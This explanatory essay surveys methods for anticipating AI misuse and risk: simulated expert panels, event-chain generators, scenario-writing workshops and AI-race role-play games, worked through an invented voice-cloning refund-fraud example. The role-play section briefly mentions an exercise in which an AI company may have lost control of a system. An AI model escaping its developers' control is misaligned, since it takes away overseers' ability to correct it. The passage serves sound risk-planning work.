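Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for this work. They studied Germany's energy transition up to 2050, but the procedure would be the same for misuse. The model simulated five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and European affairs. The simulated experts chose 15 factors with three states each, debated every score, and agreed on a number from −3 to +3 and a confidence level from 1 to 5.

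To account for doubtful scores, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations with different scores in each, varying a score more when confidence in it was lower. The standard deviation was 0.2 at the highest confidence level and 1.5 at the lowest. They also added two kinds of random shock. One changed the scores, to test whether a scenario stayed consistent if the experts had misjudged an influence. The other disturbed the totals during a run, to show when a small event could tip a factor into another state. Each run moved in five-year steps, so it produced a path through time instead of a single end state.

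More of the paths reached net-zero emissions as the years passed. A second simulated panel of ten stakeholders, such as industry and consumers, then compared four paths and picked one. A third panel turned that path into numbers for energy models. Few human workshops leave a record like the panels' transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words and let a reader look up the argument behind any score.

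The chosen path is weaker evidence about the future than this may suggest. Ross and Ross told the stakeholder panel to prefer paths that reach net zero by 2050. In the chosen path, climate policy becomes much stricter in 2045, but this change came from a random draw, not from the influence of other factors. The researchers also caution that a consistent set of states can still make an incoherent story.

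They report no comparison with human experts, so we don't know whether people would have given similar scores. One AI model played all five experts, and in the tests of simulated risk estimates, personas on the same model differed little. The 10,000 runs explore uncertainty around the model's judgements, but they can't reveal a factor the model left out.

### Polyscene

Cross-impact balance usually describes an end state but not the events that lead to it. In the fraud example, it doesn't show whether the refund law or the verification system comes first, which matters to anyone planning a budget. Polyscene, the system that Abdelwahed and colleagues built, produces chains of events instead.

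The analyst lists the actors, what each wants, which events are possible, what each event requires and changes, and the current situation. Polyscene then searches for stories, which are chains of events up to a set length (the "budget"). It rejects a story if an actor does something that serves none of its aims, if an event has no connection to the rest, if nothing the organisation cares about changes, or if the story ends as the organisation already expects. From the remaining stories, it returns one for each distinct outcome. Unlike an earlier IBM system, Polyscene does not rank its stories by likelihood, so it does not favour familiar futures.

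Abdelwahed and colleagues first tried Polyscene on wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. With chains of up to five events, Polyscene found eight outcomes. Across these outcomes, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war: Iran–Israel, Iran–Ukraine, Iran–United States, Russia–Ukraine and Russia–United States. By 1 January 2026, three of those pairs had fought (Iran–Israel, Iran–United States and Russia–Ukraine), and none of the other ten had.

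Five pairs picked at random would have included all three wars about 2% of the time. But anyone who followed the news in 2020 would have done better than chance. The model's starting data comes from before 2021, but the researchers published the model in 2026, when they knew which wars had happened. They present the comparison as an illustration, not as a separate test.

The scenarios' outcomes were more accurate than the events leading up to them. In the scenario that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for help and threatens Russia before the invasion. In the scenario that ends with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran strikes first, whereas the United States struck first in June 2025. A planner would have done well to prepare for these outcomes, but might have missed the warning signs by watching for the events in the scenarios.

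Another test covered disruptions to four shipping routes: the Suez and Panama canals, the Strait of Hormuz and the port of Baltimore. The model produced three outcomes for each. The Suez outcomes included the blockage of March 2021, which the researchers don't count because they had used it to tune the model, and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023. They did not include the stoppages that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo and other manufacturers ran short of parts. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, which exceeds the limit of five events per chain. The researchers suggest that longer chains could reach a stoppage, but chains of seven events still produced three Suez outcomes. None of the three Hormuz outcomes occurred.

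The Panama test shows a more basic limit. When drought restricted the canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the country by rail. Polyscene couldn't have produced this scenario, because the model didn't include a railway. A fraud model that contained only phone calls would never produce a scenario in which criminals switch to video. The program can find surprising combinations of known events, but a crucial consideration is often an event or a motive that the analyst hasn't listed.

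### What to do with a large set

Computers can produce far more scenarios than a team can discuss. *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (Abbass, Bender and colleagues, 2009) presents a method for working out how many vehicles an army would need in different futures. It advises against averaging the results, because each describes a different possible future rather than a noisy measurement of the same one. If a fraud helpline would need 100 staff in the better scenario and 900 in the worse one, hiring 500 would suit neither. Planning for the worst case can greatly overstate what is needed. The method instead groups similar solutions and checks how each performs across all the futures. The helpline could use it to compare, say, a permanent staff of 100 with an agreement to borrow more.

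Asking a language model for scenarios directly is the easiest way to get a large set. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o mini write up to five risk scenarios for AI agents in each of 2,078 work tasks, and got 8,356. The model can go beyond a fixed list of events, so it could include a railway or a video call that an analyst forgot. But unlike cross-impact balance, this procedure doesn't check whether the parts of a story support one another, and unlike Polyscene, it doesn't check whether each event could follow from the last. The researchers also capped the number of scenarios per task, partly to avoid "highly speculative edge cases". That is reasonable for a catalogue of workplace risks, but a team looking for crucial considerations would want to read some of those cases before discarding them.

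## Workshops in which experts write or act out futures

People in a workshop can add new factors and events, while a computer can combine only those an analyst has listed. This makes workshops a better place to look for crucial considerations, the arguments or facts that would overturn a plan. In one format, each participant writes a story about the future and the others question it. In another, participants play governments, companies or criminals and react to one another's moves.

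### Writing a future in stages

The AI forecaster Eli Lifland and fellow organisers published the materials from one writing workshop as *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*. Participants described what would happen between the present and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI significantly better than the best people at every cognitive task. The workshop had three sessions:

1. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages.
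2. Participants read, discussed and revised the scenarios in groups of three, guided by forecasts.
3. The groups continued discussing and revising without set questions, then gave feedback.

The forecasts in the second session were conditional. A reader imagined that someone else's story had come true up to a certain stage, then gave a median date for the arrival of ASI. Readers also answered similar questions about the probability that humanity would lose power and the probability of a good future.

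These prompts could be adapted to misuse. Suppose the team studying voice-cloning fraud asks readers how likely it is that most large banks will stop taking payment instructions by phone by 2030. One reader says 30% before the story and again after its first stage, in which cloning becomes free, but 70% after the second stage, in which insurers refuse to cover payments made by phone. The team then knows that insurers' decisions affect this reader's forecast, and can check whether its plan accounts for them. If another reader stays at 30% throughout, the two have found a crux.

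However, experience so far gives little support to this part of the format. Nearly all of the 23 people who completed the feedback survey called the workshop a good use of their time, but they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. A reader commented on the materials that they and Romeo Dean had run a modified version for a student group, with two hours of reading and discussion followed by four hours that alternated between silent writing and small-group discussion. They removed the conditional forecasts and thought the workshop was better without them. They also added forecasts of seven AI benchmarks, but this was too many for the time, and in hindsight they would have used about three.

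Organisers ran a shorter version at The Curve, an AI conference, in late 2024. Its template, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, gives participants 35 minutes to describe how someone creates the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), then 40 minutes to describe what follows. It defines AGI as AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task and is faster and cheaper. The questions include which actor reaches AGI first, whether anyone steals the model and how others react. Participants are meant to give their genuine best guess in as much detail as possible, not to entertain or prove a point. The template advises organisers to allow more time if they can.

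Experts who write or act out a future have to say who does what, and when, which can expose a conflict between two of their beliefs. For example, an expert may expect phone companies to verify nearly every call by 2028 and also expect voice-cloning fraud to double every year until 2030. Each belief sounds reasonable alone, but an expert who puts both in one story has to explain how the criminals get past the verification.

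Writers under time pressure can also add details they don't strongly believe. One participant at The Curve wrote that superintelligence would arrive ten years after AGI. Readers of the published story objected to this gap more than to anything else. The writer explained that they had added it as time was running out, partly to provoke debate. Organisers could ask writers to mark the details they would defend, so that readers don't mistake the others for forecasts.

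If every participant writes about the future they think most likely, the stories may all miss the same crucial considerations. An organiser could ask half the group for a best guess and the other half for a future that would surprise their colleagues.

### Acting out a future

In a role-play, other players can resist the plot, which no character can do when a lone writer controls the whole story. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a game about AI that they developed over two years and more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. They consider role-play most suitable when the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact and nobody has a clear list of the available choices.

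A typical game went as follows:

1. The facilitator settled the starting situation and the roles, and briefed the players, sometimes in individual meetings of 15 to 30 minutes.
2. In each turn, which covered one or two years, players negotiated and then chose private and public actions.
3. The facilitator decided what each action achieved, sometimes with the help of random numbers, and announced the new state of the world.
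4. After four to eight turns, everyone discussed what had happened.

Players pursued their role's goals under realistic constraints. The designers suggested that about one action in ten be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of being taken. A player who always chose the most likely action would leave out the unlikely decisions that real governments and companies sometimes make.

In the early games, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, reports that someone had developed AGI, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. This freedom let the designers explore many futures, but it made patterns hard to find.

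They therefore built a more structured game with eight roles: the president and defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and head of the AI laboratory at Alphabet and at Tencent. Players assigned a limited supply of AI researchers to projects on a "technology tree", where earlier advances unlock later ones, and rolled dice to see which projects succeeded. The game became Intelligence Rising. In its later form, four teams each choose two policy actions per turn and divide their research effort without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together.

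Fixed roles make games easier to compare, but they limit what players can discover. In early games, the designers found that teams without the capacity to develop or govern advanced AI had few options and rarely affected the outcome. Leaving such teams out makes sense in a game about the race to build AI, but in a workshop on misuse, a ransomware gang needs its own players, goals and budget.

Scripted exercises restrict players further. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis simulation that it describes in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Participants played US agencies and foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible discovery of AGI in China. One participant concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for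 any of these events. This finding is useful, but it concerns a crisis that the organisers had chosen. *AgentBnB* (2025), which presents a computer-supported cybersecurity exercise, lists heavy reliance on predetermined scripts among the common weaknesses of traditional exercises. A script can help organisers test whether people are ready for a known problem, but it is less likely to reveal a new one.

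### What 43 games suggested about AI races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. The theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and teams often learned near the end that a rival had stolen the work that had put them ahead. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement secretly.

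In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, because it feared that the leader would impose its values permanently. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires a prior agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy. The possibility that a larger lead might provoke an attack is a candidate crucial consideration for a government that plans to reduce risk by helping the most careful developer stay ahead.

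No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all games and many players knew the arguments for it. Companies often spent much of the game urging governments to take safety seriously, then cut corners at the end.

The evidence for these patterns is limited because facilitators completed a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. Statements about "most games" therefore rest partly on the memories of three facilitators. To reduce their influence on one another, the facilitators first listed their observations separately, and a colleague who had not run the games then led a session to group them.

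Some of the patterns also follow from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so their finding that governments reacted too slowly partly reflects that design. The players' refusal to delay is more interesting because they had a real alternative. But they also had victory conditions, the game was about to end, and none of them would live with the consequences of deploying an unsafe system.

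### Getting considerations out of a story

Participants may finish a day of writing or role-play with good stories but no clear idea of what to do differently. *AgentBnB* notes that organisers of cybersecurity exercises rarely record the lessons formally. Several techniques can help.

The simplest way to find new considerations in a workshop is to record surprises. The British worksheet *Scenarios* ends with a discussion of what surprised participants and which futures they found most comfortable and most challenging. It is better to write surprises down as they happen, since an event can look obvious by the end of the day. The Intelligence Rising form has fields for the key events at four points in the game and for ratings of 11 recurring themes. The ratings make games easier to compare, but a facilitator looking for new considerations should also ask which events had not happened in any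 earlier game.

Participants can then check which plans would fail in each future. In the UK Government's *Policy Stress-testing* worksheet, they test every policy against every scenario. In *Scenarios Workshop Introduction and Roadmap* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, each group proposes up to five measures for its own future, and another group judges how useful they would be in a different one. People are likely to be less protective of measures they didn't write. According to the forum post *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in only some.

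Voting can show a facilitator which differences between futures to examine. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), each expert divided 100 points among possible investments for a given future and vetoed one to three as wasteful in that future. If an investment scores well in three futures but many experts veto it in the fourth, the facilitator should ask what is different about the fourth.

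In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, participants imagine that the plan has already failed and each write down why before anyone speaks. They may identify causes that none of the scenarios include, and people with private doubts don't have to be the first to criticise the plan aloud.

A key-assumption check tests the beliefs behind a plan. In *Module 6*, a training guide from the government foresight body Policy Horizons Canada, participants return to the assumptions they listed at the start of the study. A small group for each scenario rates every assumption as credible, uncertain or vulnerable in that scenario, and proposes a more robust replacement for any that are vulnerable. The groups then meet to rewrite the assumptions that were vulnerable in more than one scenario. In a search for crucial considerations, an assumption that is vulnerable in only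 one scenario also deserves attention if the whole plan depends on it.

After a role-play, the facilitator also has to separate insights about the world from events that happened only because of the game's rules. Avin and colleagues hold a debrief immediately after the last turn. The facilitator reveals everything that was secret, and players judge how well they met their role's goals and name the developments that surprised them. They also record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved a move, because a player who knows the field may realise that a decisive move could never have worked.

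Artefacts of a game are not always easy to separate from real problems. In the structured game, the number of possible research projects overwhelmed some players, who picked one at random or took the first that seemed good enough. Avin and colleagues regard this as partly an artefact, but think it may reflect a real problem if AI speeds up research and decision-makers face more options than they can assess.

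Replaying a game under different rules would help to identify which results are artefacts of the rules, but few experts have time to play twice. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models as players in simulated nuclear crises, points out that models can play thousands of games. A facilitator could use them to check whether a surprising move still works when a rule changes, but this wouldn't show whether people would make the same move.

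### From an unexpected move to a candidate consideration

In an invented example, the fraud team favours a law that would make banks refund victims of voice cloning, because this would give banks a reason to pay for caller verification. The team tests the plan in a role-play between the government, the banks, the phone companies and a fraud gang.

The government passes the law in the second turn. The gang then stops deceiving people and instead pays bank customers to send it money, claim that a cloned voice fooled them and share the refund. The other players had expected it to clone more voices or move to video. The facilitator decides that banks will detect half of the false claims. By the fourth turn, banks are losing more to false claims than to real ones and have stopped accepting large payments by phone.

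| Question in the debrief | Answer |
|---|---|
| What was the surprise? | The gang made money from refunds without deceiving any customers. |
| Which parts may be artefacts? | The gang could recruit customers at no risk, and the facilitator guessed the detection rate. |
| What is left without them? | Paying refunds on a customer's word still rewards false claims, though perhaps fewer. |
| Which assumption does it threaten? | Everyone who claims a refund is a victim. |
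| What is the candidate consideration? | A refund law could create more fraud than it prevents. |
| How could someone check it? | Compare claims before and after the law in countries that already require refunds. |

The team can also work out how large the effect would have to be. Suppose the law would prevent £100 million of fraud a year and cost £20 million to run. It would do more harm than good if banks paid out over £80 million a year on false claims, which is 20,000 claims of £4,000 each. The team projected about 45,600 genuine cases for 2030, so there would have to be almost half as many false claims as genuine ones. With only 2,000 false claims, the team could keep the law and add stricter checks.

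The role-play can't show which figure is closer to the truth, but one unexpected move in it has given the team a specific question that was missing from the original plan.

### What workshops change in people's judgement

Phadnis and colleagues searched for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. In a 1993 experiment, business students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges for their forecasts. In a 1996 experiment, psychology students who used scenarios became more confident than a control group. The third, from 2013, found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The students in the 2013 experiment also rated their own decisions as better.

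Phadnis and colleagues then studied experts at three one-day workshops on American freight transport. The experts judged possible investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Before and after each of the first two workshops, they said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. 55% of the judgements changed at the first workshop and 69% at the second, but average confidence at the second barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%.

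How experts changed their minds depended on the future they had spent the morning discussing. When experts at the second workshop changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of changes overall. For investments that were wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. The researchers had assigned experts to scenarios at random, which strengthens the result. But they classified investments as useful or wasteful by the experts' own votes that morning, so some people may have repeated the opinion they had just expressed.

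This is a reason to show participants several futures before they decide. It also suggests a workshop will have less effect on the people surest of the plan. Experts who were certain of a judgement before the second workshop changed it after the morning session only 37% of the time, compared with 71% for all judgements.

At the third workshop, experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. Flexibility is valuable if someone may later discover a flaw in the plan. None of the three workshops had a control group, so a day of ordinary discussion might have had similar effects.

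The results of these studies are mixed partly because researchers measured different things. The width of a forecast's range, confidence in a single number and confidence in a recommendation can each change without the others. The studies also differed in how much participants knew about the subject and in whether there was a control group. If the only aim is to reduce bias, training may be a more direct way. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with most of the national risk analysts in one European country, in which the analysts' bias fell after training that used no scenarios.

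The evidence for role-play is about forecasting. Avin and colleagues cite work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong, who asked people to predict decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted predicted the decisions much more accurately. The researchers could check these predictions against real decisions, but nobody can yet do that for a game set in 2035.

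None of these studies measured whether participants found a crucial consideration that they would otherwise have missed. A direct test would assign some groups to a workshop and others to an open discussion of the same length. Judges who didn't know which group produced each idea could then rate how new it was and whether it would change the plan.

### Facilitators, guest lists and vivid stories

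A workshop's results depend heavily on what participants read beforehand. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* (Crawford, 2023) summarises nine studies with managers, executives and postgraduates on three continents. Real but one-sided information about the business environment greatly changed the scenarios participants developed and biased their judgements of plausibility. The paper is an unpublished conference presentation, but organisers can guard against the problem with little effort by giving groups different briefings. A consideration that comes up in every group is less likely to be a product of the briefing.

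In a role-play, the facilitator has even more influence. A facilitator who thinks banks are good at detecting fraud would have let the gang's refund scheme fail, and the players might have forgotten it. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising all helped design the game, and they acknowledge that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Military wargamers know this problem well. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies wargaming practice to AI-judged evaluations, cites a 2013 article by Stephen Downes-Martin that calls adjudication the "Diabolus in Machina", or devil in the machine, of wargaming. One remedy is a "white cell", a separate person or team that judges the moves. Another is to have different facilitators run the same game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other teams to develop and run their own games.

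Who takes part also matters. Players came to Intelligence Rising mainly through word of mouth, and about half of the games took place in Britain. Players with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets. *Exploring Individual Differences in Scenario Planning Workshops* (Franco, Meadows and Armstrong, 2013) considers less visible differences in participants' cognitive styles, which are their habitual ways of taking in and organising information.

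Players also find some roles easier than others. Players in Intelligence Rising, mostly from Europe and the United States, were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. The facilitators report that China acted more consistently than the United States to reduce catastrophic risks in the games, but this may reflect how Western players imagine China more than how China would act. For the same reason, a misuse workshop in which AI researchers play criminals should also include people who have investigated real gangs.

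Participants may also reject a future because it feels strange. Many players of Intelligence Rising resisted the idea that one company could become powerful enough to control the future. The facilitators point to the East India Company as a precedent. If a group dismisses an idea quickly, the facilitator should ask why before moving on.

Vivid stories create the opposite problem. Avin warns that popular fiction about AI can focus people's attention on extreme or misleading futures and draw it away from more nuanced ones. A workshop's most dramatic story can have the same effect. Lifland, who co-wrote a detailed scenario about AI, discussed it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He largely agreed that many of the scenario's concrete details were unlikely, and said that the writers had tried to get the most important points right.

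A facilitator can test a consideration by writing it in one sentence, without the characters or plot, and showing it to someone who wasn't at the workshop. "People could claim refunds for frauds that never happened" is still a good objection to the refund law on its own. "Banks will stop accepting large payments by phone" is much less convincing, because in the game it depended on the facilitator's guess that half of the false claims would succeed.

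## Choosing between estimation and scenario workshops, and combining them

The fraud team identified the possibility of false refund claims through role-play, but the exercise couldn't show how many to expect. A panel of experts could estimate that number, but only after someone had thought to ask about such claims.

| | Expert elicitation | Scenario workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How likely or how large is a specified thing? | What have we left out that would change the plan? |
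| Participants | People who know the quantity, or who have a record of accurate forecasts | People who know different parts of the problem, including some who can play the opponent |
| Role of disagreement | Measures uncertainty, or exposes a badly worded question | Supplies ideas to check |
| Output | A probability or a distribution, with reasons | Stories, weak assumptions and candidate considerations |
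| Test of success | Estimates match what happens | A candidate survives checking and changes the plan |
| Typical failure | A precise answer to the wrong question | A vivid story that nobody checks |

### Outliers and scores

If a panel member keeps an extreme answer after the discussion and persuades nobody, that answer will have little effect on a median. This is usually sensible, because most lone extreme answers are wrong.

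In a workshop, a wrong idea wastes only the time it takes to check. Suppose one lone objection in 20 is right, each check costs £50,000, and a correct objection saves £10 million. Checking all 20 costs £1 million, so the team gains £9 million even though 19 objections were wrong. We should therefore judge a panel by its average error and a workshop by its best idea. Disagreement can also be more useful in a workshop. The split in the Cybench pilot left the organisers with an average that nobody believed, but it would have been the main discovery of a workshop.

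Organisers can score the panel's answers but not the workshop's ideas, and for AI misuse they can mostly score only answers to short-term questions. If false refund claims become common in 2029, the fraud team will know that its workshop produced one good idea, but not what the workshop missed or whether an ordinary meeting would have produced the same idea. An insurer who has to defend a price can cite a panel's record, but would have to justify a workshop's idea by explaining the reasoning behind it.

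### Which method to start with

Before choosing a method, the people commissioning the work can try to write down the decision, the options and the result that would make them switch from one to another. They need an estimate if they can write down all three, and a workshop if they can't list the options or say what would change their minds.

| Situation | Start with | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold to set | Elicitation, with attention to the upper end of the range | A workshop to look for missing routes to harm |
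| A safeguard to price | Elicitation of the harm with and without it | A role-play of how attackers would respond |
| A strategy to choose | A workshop | Elicitation of the considerations that could reverse the choice |
| A new field to survey | A broad scan for issues | Elicitation for the few that look most serious |

The practitioners at a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues (2026) said that thresholds and safeguards need different risk models. A regulator enforcing a threshold needs a model that shows clearly which side of it an AI system falls on, while a regulator choosing a safeguard needs one that accurately represents how the safeguard would interrupt an attack.

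The practitioners also warned that many current risk models in effect give a lower bound, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Suppose a developer won't release an AI model that adds more than $100 million of expected harm a year, and the nine scenarios in its risk model add up to $70 million. The developer can't conclude that the AI model is safe to release, since the missing scenarios might add another $50 million. If the nine scenarios added up to $120 million, the developer could decide against release without estimating the missing ones.

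Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on a ranking of safeguards may be more useful than an accurate estimate of total harm. Annual losses might be $40 million under one risk model and $400 million under another, while safeguard A prevents more harm than safeguard B under both. An agency that has already decided to buy one of the two, at equal prices, can then choose A, but it needs a better estimate of the losses to decide whether to buy either. If A halves the losses and costs $30 million a year, it is worth buying under the second model but not the first.

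In a new field, nobody has a list of misuses to ask a panel about. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, assess a misuse in three stages: whether an AI system could do it, how well, and whether people use it that way. They add a "Stage 0" before these, in which someone identifies the misuse. For this stage they suggest asking experts, studying past incidents, working through lists of risks, following policymakers' concerns and looking for weak points in important systems. Most of these methods start from dangers already described, so a workshop adds the most where future misuses are unlikely to resemble past ones.

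The rule only determines which method to use first. Koessler and Schuett did not find a specific trigger for using each technique they reviewed, and they advise AI companies to use several in any situation.

### Designs that lie between the two

Many projects mix the methods. A workshop in Oxford in February 2017 led to a widely cited report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The organisers invited specialists in cybersecurity, AI, counter-terrorism and law enforcement, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Bad actors and AI*. On the first day, participants heard talks that emphasised underexplored risks, then discussed scenarios, and then defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable, and the organisers used the vote to focus the report.

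The vote set priorities for writing and research without estimating any risk. That suited a field with few studies, but a government can't use a vote to work out how much to spend. The report acknowledges many disagreements among its co-authors without measuring them. Its list of 36 participants includes many people from universities, AI companies and research institutes but nobody from a police force.

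Two years later, University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime held a two-day workshop that produced a ranking of possible AI-enabled crimes. The 31 participants included ten from the public sector, among them police and defence staff. The organisers supplied a list of crimes, and six small groups could add their own. Each group sorted the crimes on four grids, one each for harm, criminal profit, achievability and how hard they would be to defeat. Each grid had 16 squares in seven columns, scored from −3 to +3, with one square in each outermost column and four in the middle column. Groups therefore had to decide which crimes stood out, without having to argue about those in the middle.

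The organisers averaged and standardised the scores, then combined them:

severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The first sum represents likelihood and the second represents impact. Audio and video impersonation, which includes voice cloning, ranked first among 18 crimes, and art forgery ranked last.

Taking the lower of the two sums moves rare catastrophes down the list. A crime with −2 for likelihood and +5 for impact gets a severity of −2, the same as a crime with −2 for both. A risk modeller who multiplied probability by harm might rank the first crime far above the second. The grids also show only relative positions, so the results would look the same if all 18 crimes were trivial. Someone looking for crucial considerations would most want to see disagreement, but the organisers had too little data to analyse how the groups differed.

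Horizon scanners, who look for early signs of important change, have adapted the IDEA protocol to score issues instead of quantities. In a 2020 scan of bioengineering, 38 participants proposed issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again. The final list of 20 included malicious uses of chemicals that act on the brain. Discussion can raise the scores of an issue that only one person understands at first, but averaging may still keep it off the list. An issue with scores of 900, 100, 100, 100 and 100 averages 260 and ranks below one that everybody scores at 300. Scanners could reserve a few places on the list for the issues with the widest spread of scores.

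A large survey can also collect both kinds of answer. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 practitioners, most of them current or former US government staff, more than 70 questions and received over 1,000 open-ended answers. Adversarial misuse was the most common concern, and 72% put it among their top three threats. The researchers used the written answers to describe where respondents agreed and disagreed. In a survey, however, researchers can't ask a respondent to explain an odd remark or see how other participants would respond to it.

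### Searching for cruxes

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a broader question than misuse. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance at 20% and the unworried group at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected one of the best of these questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point, and neither group moved far towards the other. The search showed that evidence from the next few years would probably leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

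In a related project, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would greatly change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier event had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

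The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, defined here as the expected change in a forecaster's belief. Interview questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The interviews also raised different subjects, with concrete harms from AI making up 20% of their questions, compared with 7% of the platforms' questions.

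Even so, the most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored only 6.3% of the maximum. The ranking also depends on eight people, all relatively sceptical of the risk. The experts, who were more worried, tended to prefer questions about whether developers had aligned advanced AI with human intentions.

This score also measures changes in belief, not in decisions. Someone looking for crucial considerations should instead rank questions by how much the answer could improve the decision.

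### A combined sequence for the refund law

The fraud team can now take its refund law through both methods. All the figures are invented. As before, the law is worth £80 million a year if nothing else goes wrong. The workshop produced four candidate considerations, and the team makes a rough guess at each:

| Candidate | Chance | Value of the law if true | Value of finding out first |
|---|---|---|---|
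| Many people make false claims | 30% | −£60 million | £18 million |
| Criminals move to video calls | 60% | £30 million | £0 |
| Banks delay honest customers' payments | 40% | £40 million | £0 |
| Customers become careless | 10% | −£20 million | £2 million |

The last column is the chance that the candidate is true, multiplied by the loss the team would avoid by dropping the law. The move to video is the most likely candidate, but finding out about it first is worth nothing because the law would still be worth passing.

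The table treats each candidate separately, so the team should also check combinations. A move to video lowers the law's value by £50 million and payment delays lower it by £40 million. If both happened, the law would be worth −£10 million. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 24%, and finding out whether both will happen before deciding on the law would be worth £2.4 million, more than finding out about customer carelessness.

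False claims deserve the panel's time. The team needs conditional questions because the number of false claims depends on how Parliament writes the law. It also needs an outcome that someone could observe, since a successful false claim looks genuine. So it asks, "If the law takes effect in 2028 and customers must file a police report, how many false claims would a full audit find in the first year?" A second version leaves out the police report. The organisers can later estimate the answer from a random sample of claims.

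Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) uses a similar format for four of the extinction questions, asking for one forecast that assumes an event happens and another that assumes it doesn't. The fraud team can score only the forecast for the version of the law that Parliament passes.

Five experts answer. Without a police report, all of them expect more than 20,000 false claims of £4,000 each, which would make the law a mistake. With a police report, their final answers are 6,000, 8,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 40,000:

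| Estimate used | False claims | Cost | Value of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8,000 | £32 million | £48 million |
| Mean | 14,400 | £57.6 million | £22.4 million |
| Highest answer | 40,000 | £160 million | −£80 million |

The law with a police report does better on both the median and the mean. But the expert who answered 40,000 wrote that gangs could use AI agents to file claims and police reports in the names of real customers, a possibility that an analyst who looked only at the numbers would miss. The other four experts and the workshop players had assumed that every false claim needs a willing customer.

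The team should now go back to a workshop, because the expert has questioned the structure of the problem and not just a value within it. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a forum post, similarly suggests that individual forecasters consider whether another person's question belongs in their own model. The team could hold a half-day session with someone who investigates identity theft and someone who runs a police reporting website. If they propose that banks confirm each claim with the customer in a branch, the team has a third version of the law, and the panel can estimate false claims for that version too.

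The team can stop when a round of reasons produces no new option and no new route to harm, or when the effort of another round would outweigh any plausible benefit. McCaslin and colleagues found their process very labour-intensive. They suggest shorter interviews and only one or two forecasting questions from each.

### Gaps that risk modellers see

The 22 practitioners at the 2026 workshop worked mainly on estimation, but scenario methods could help fill several of the gaps they identified. They were concerned that most risk models describe a single point in time and don't account for defenders adapting. Modellers can add the defenders' responses, but this gives them more factors to estimate. A role-play is an easier way to find out which responses matter enough to add.

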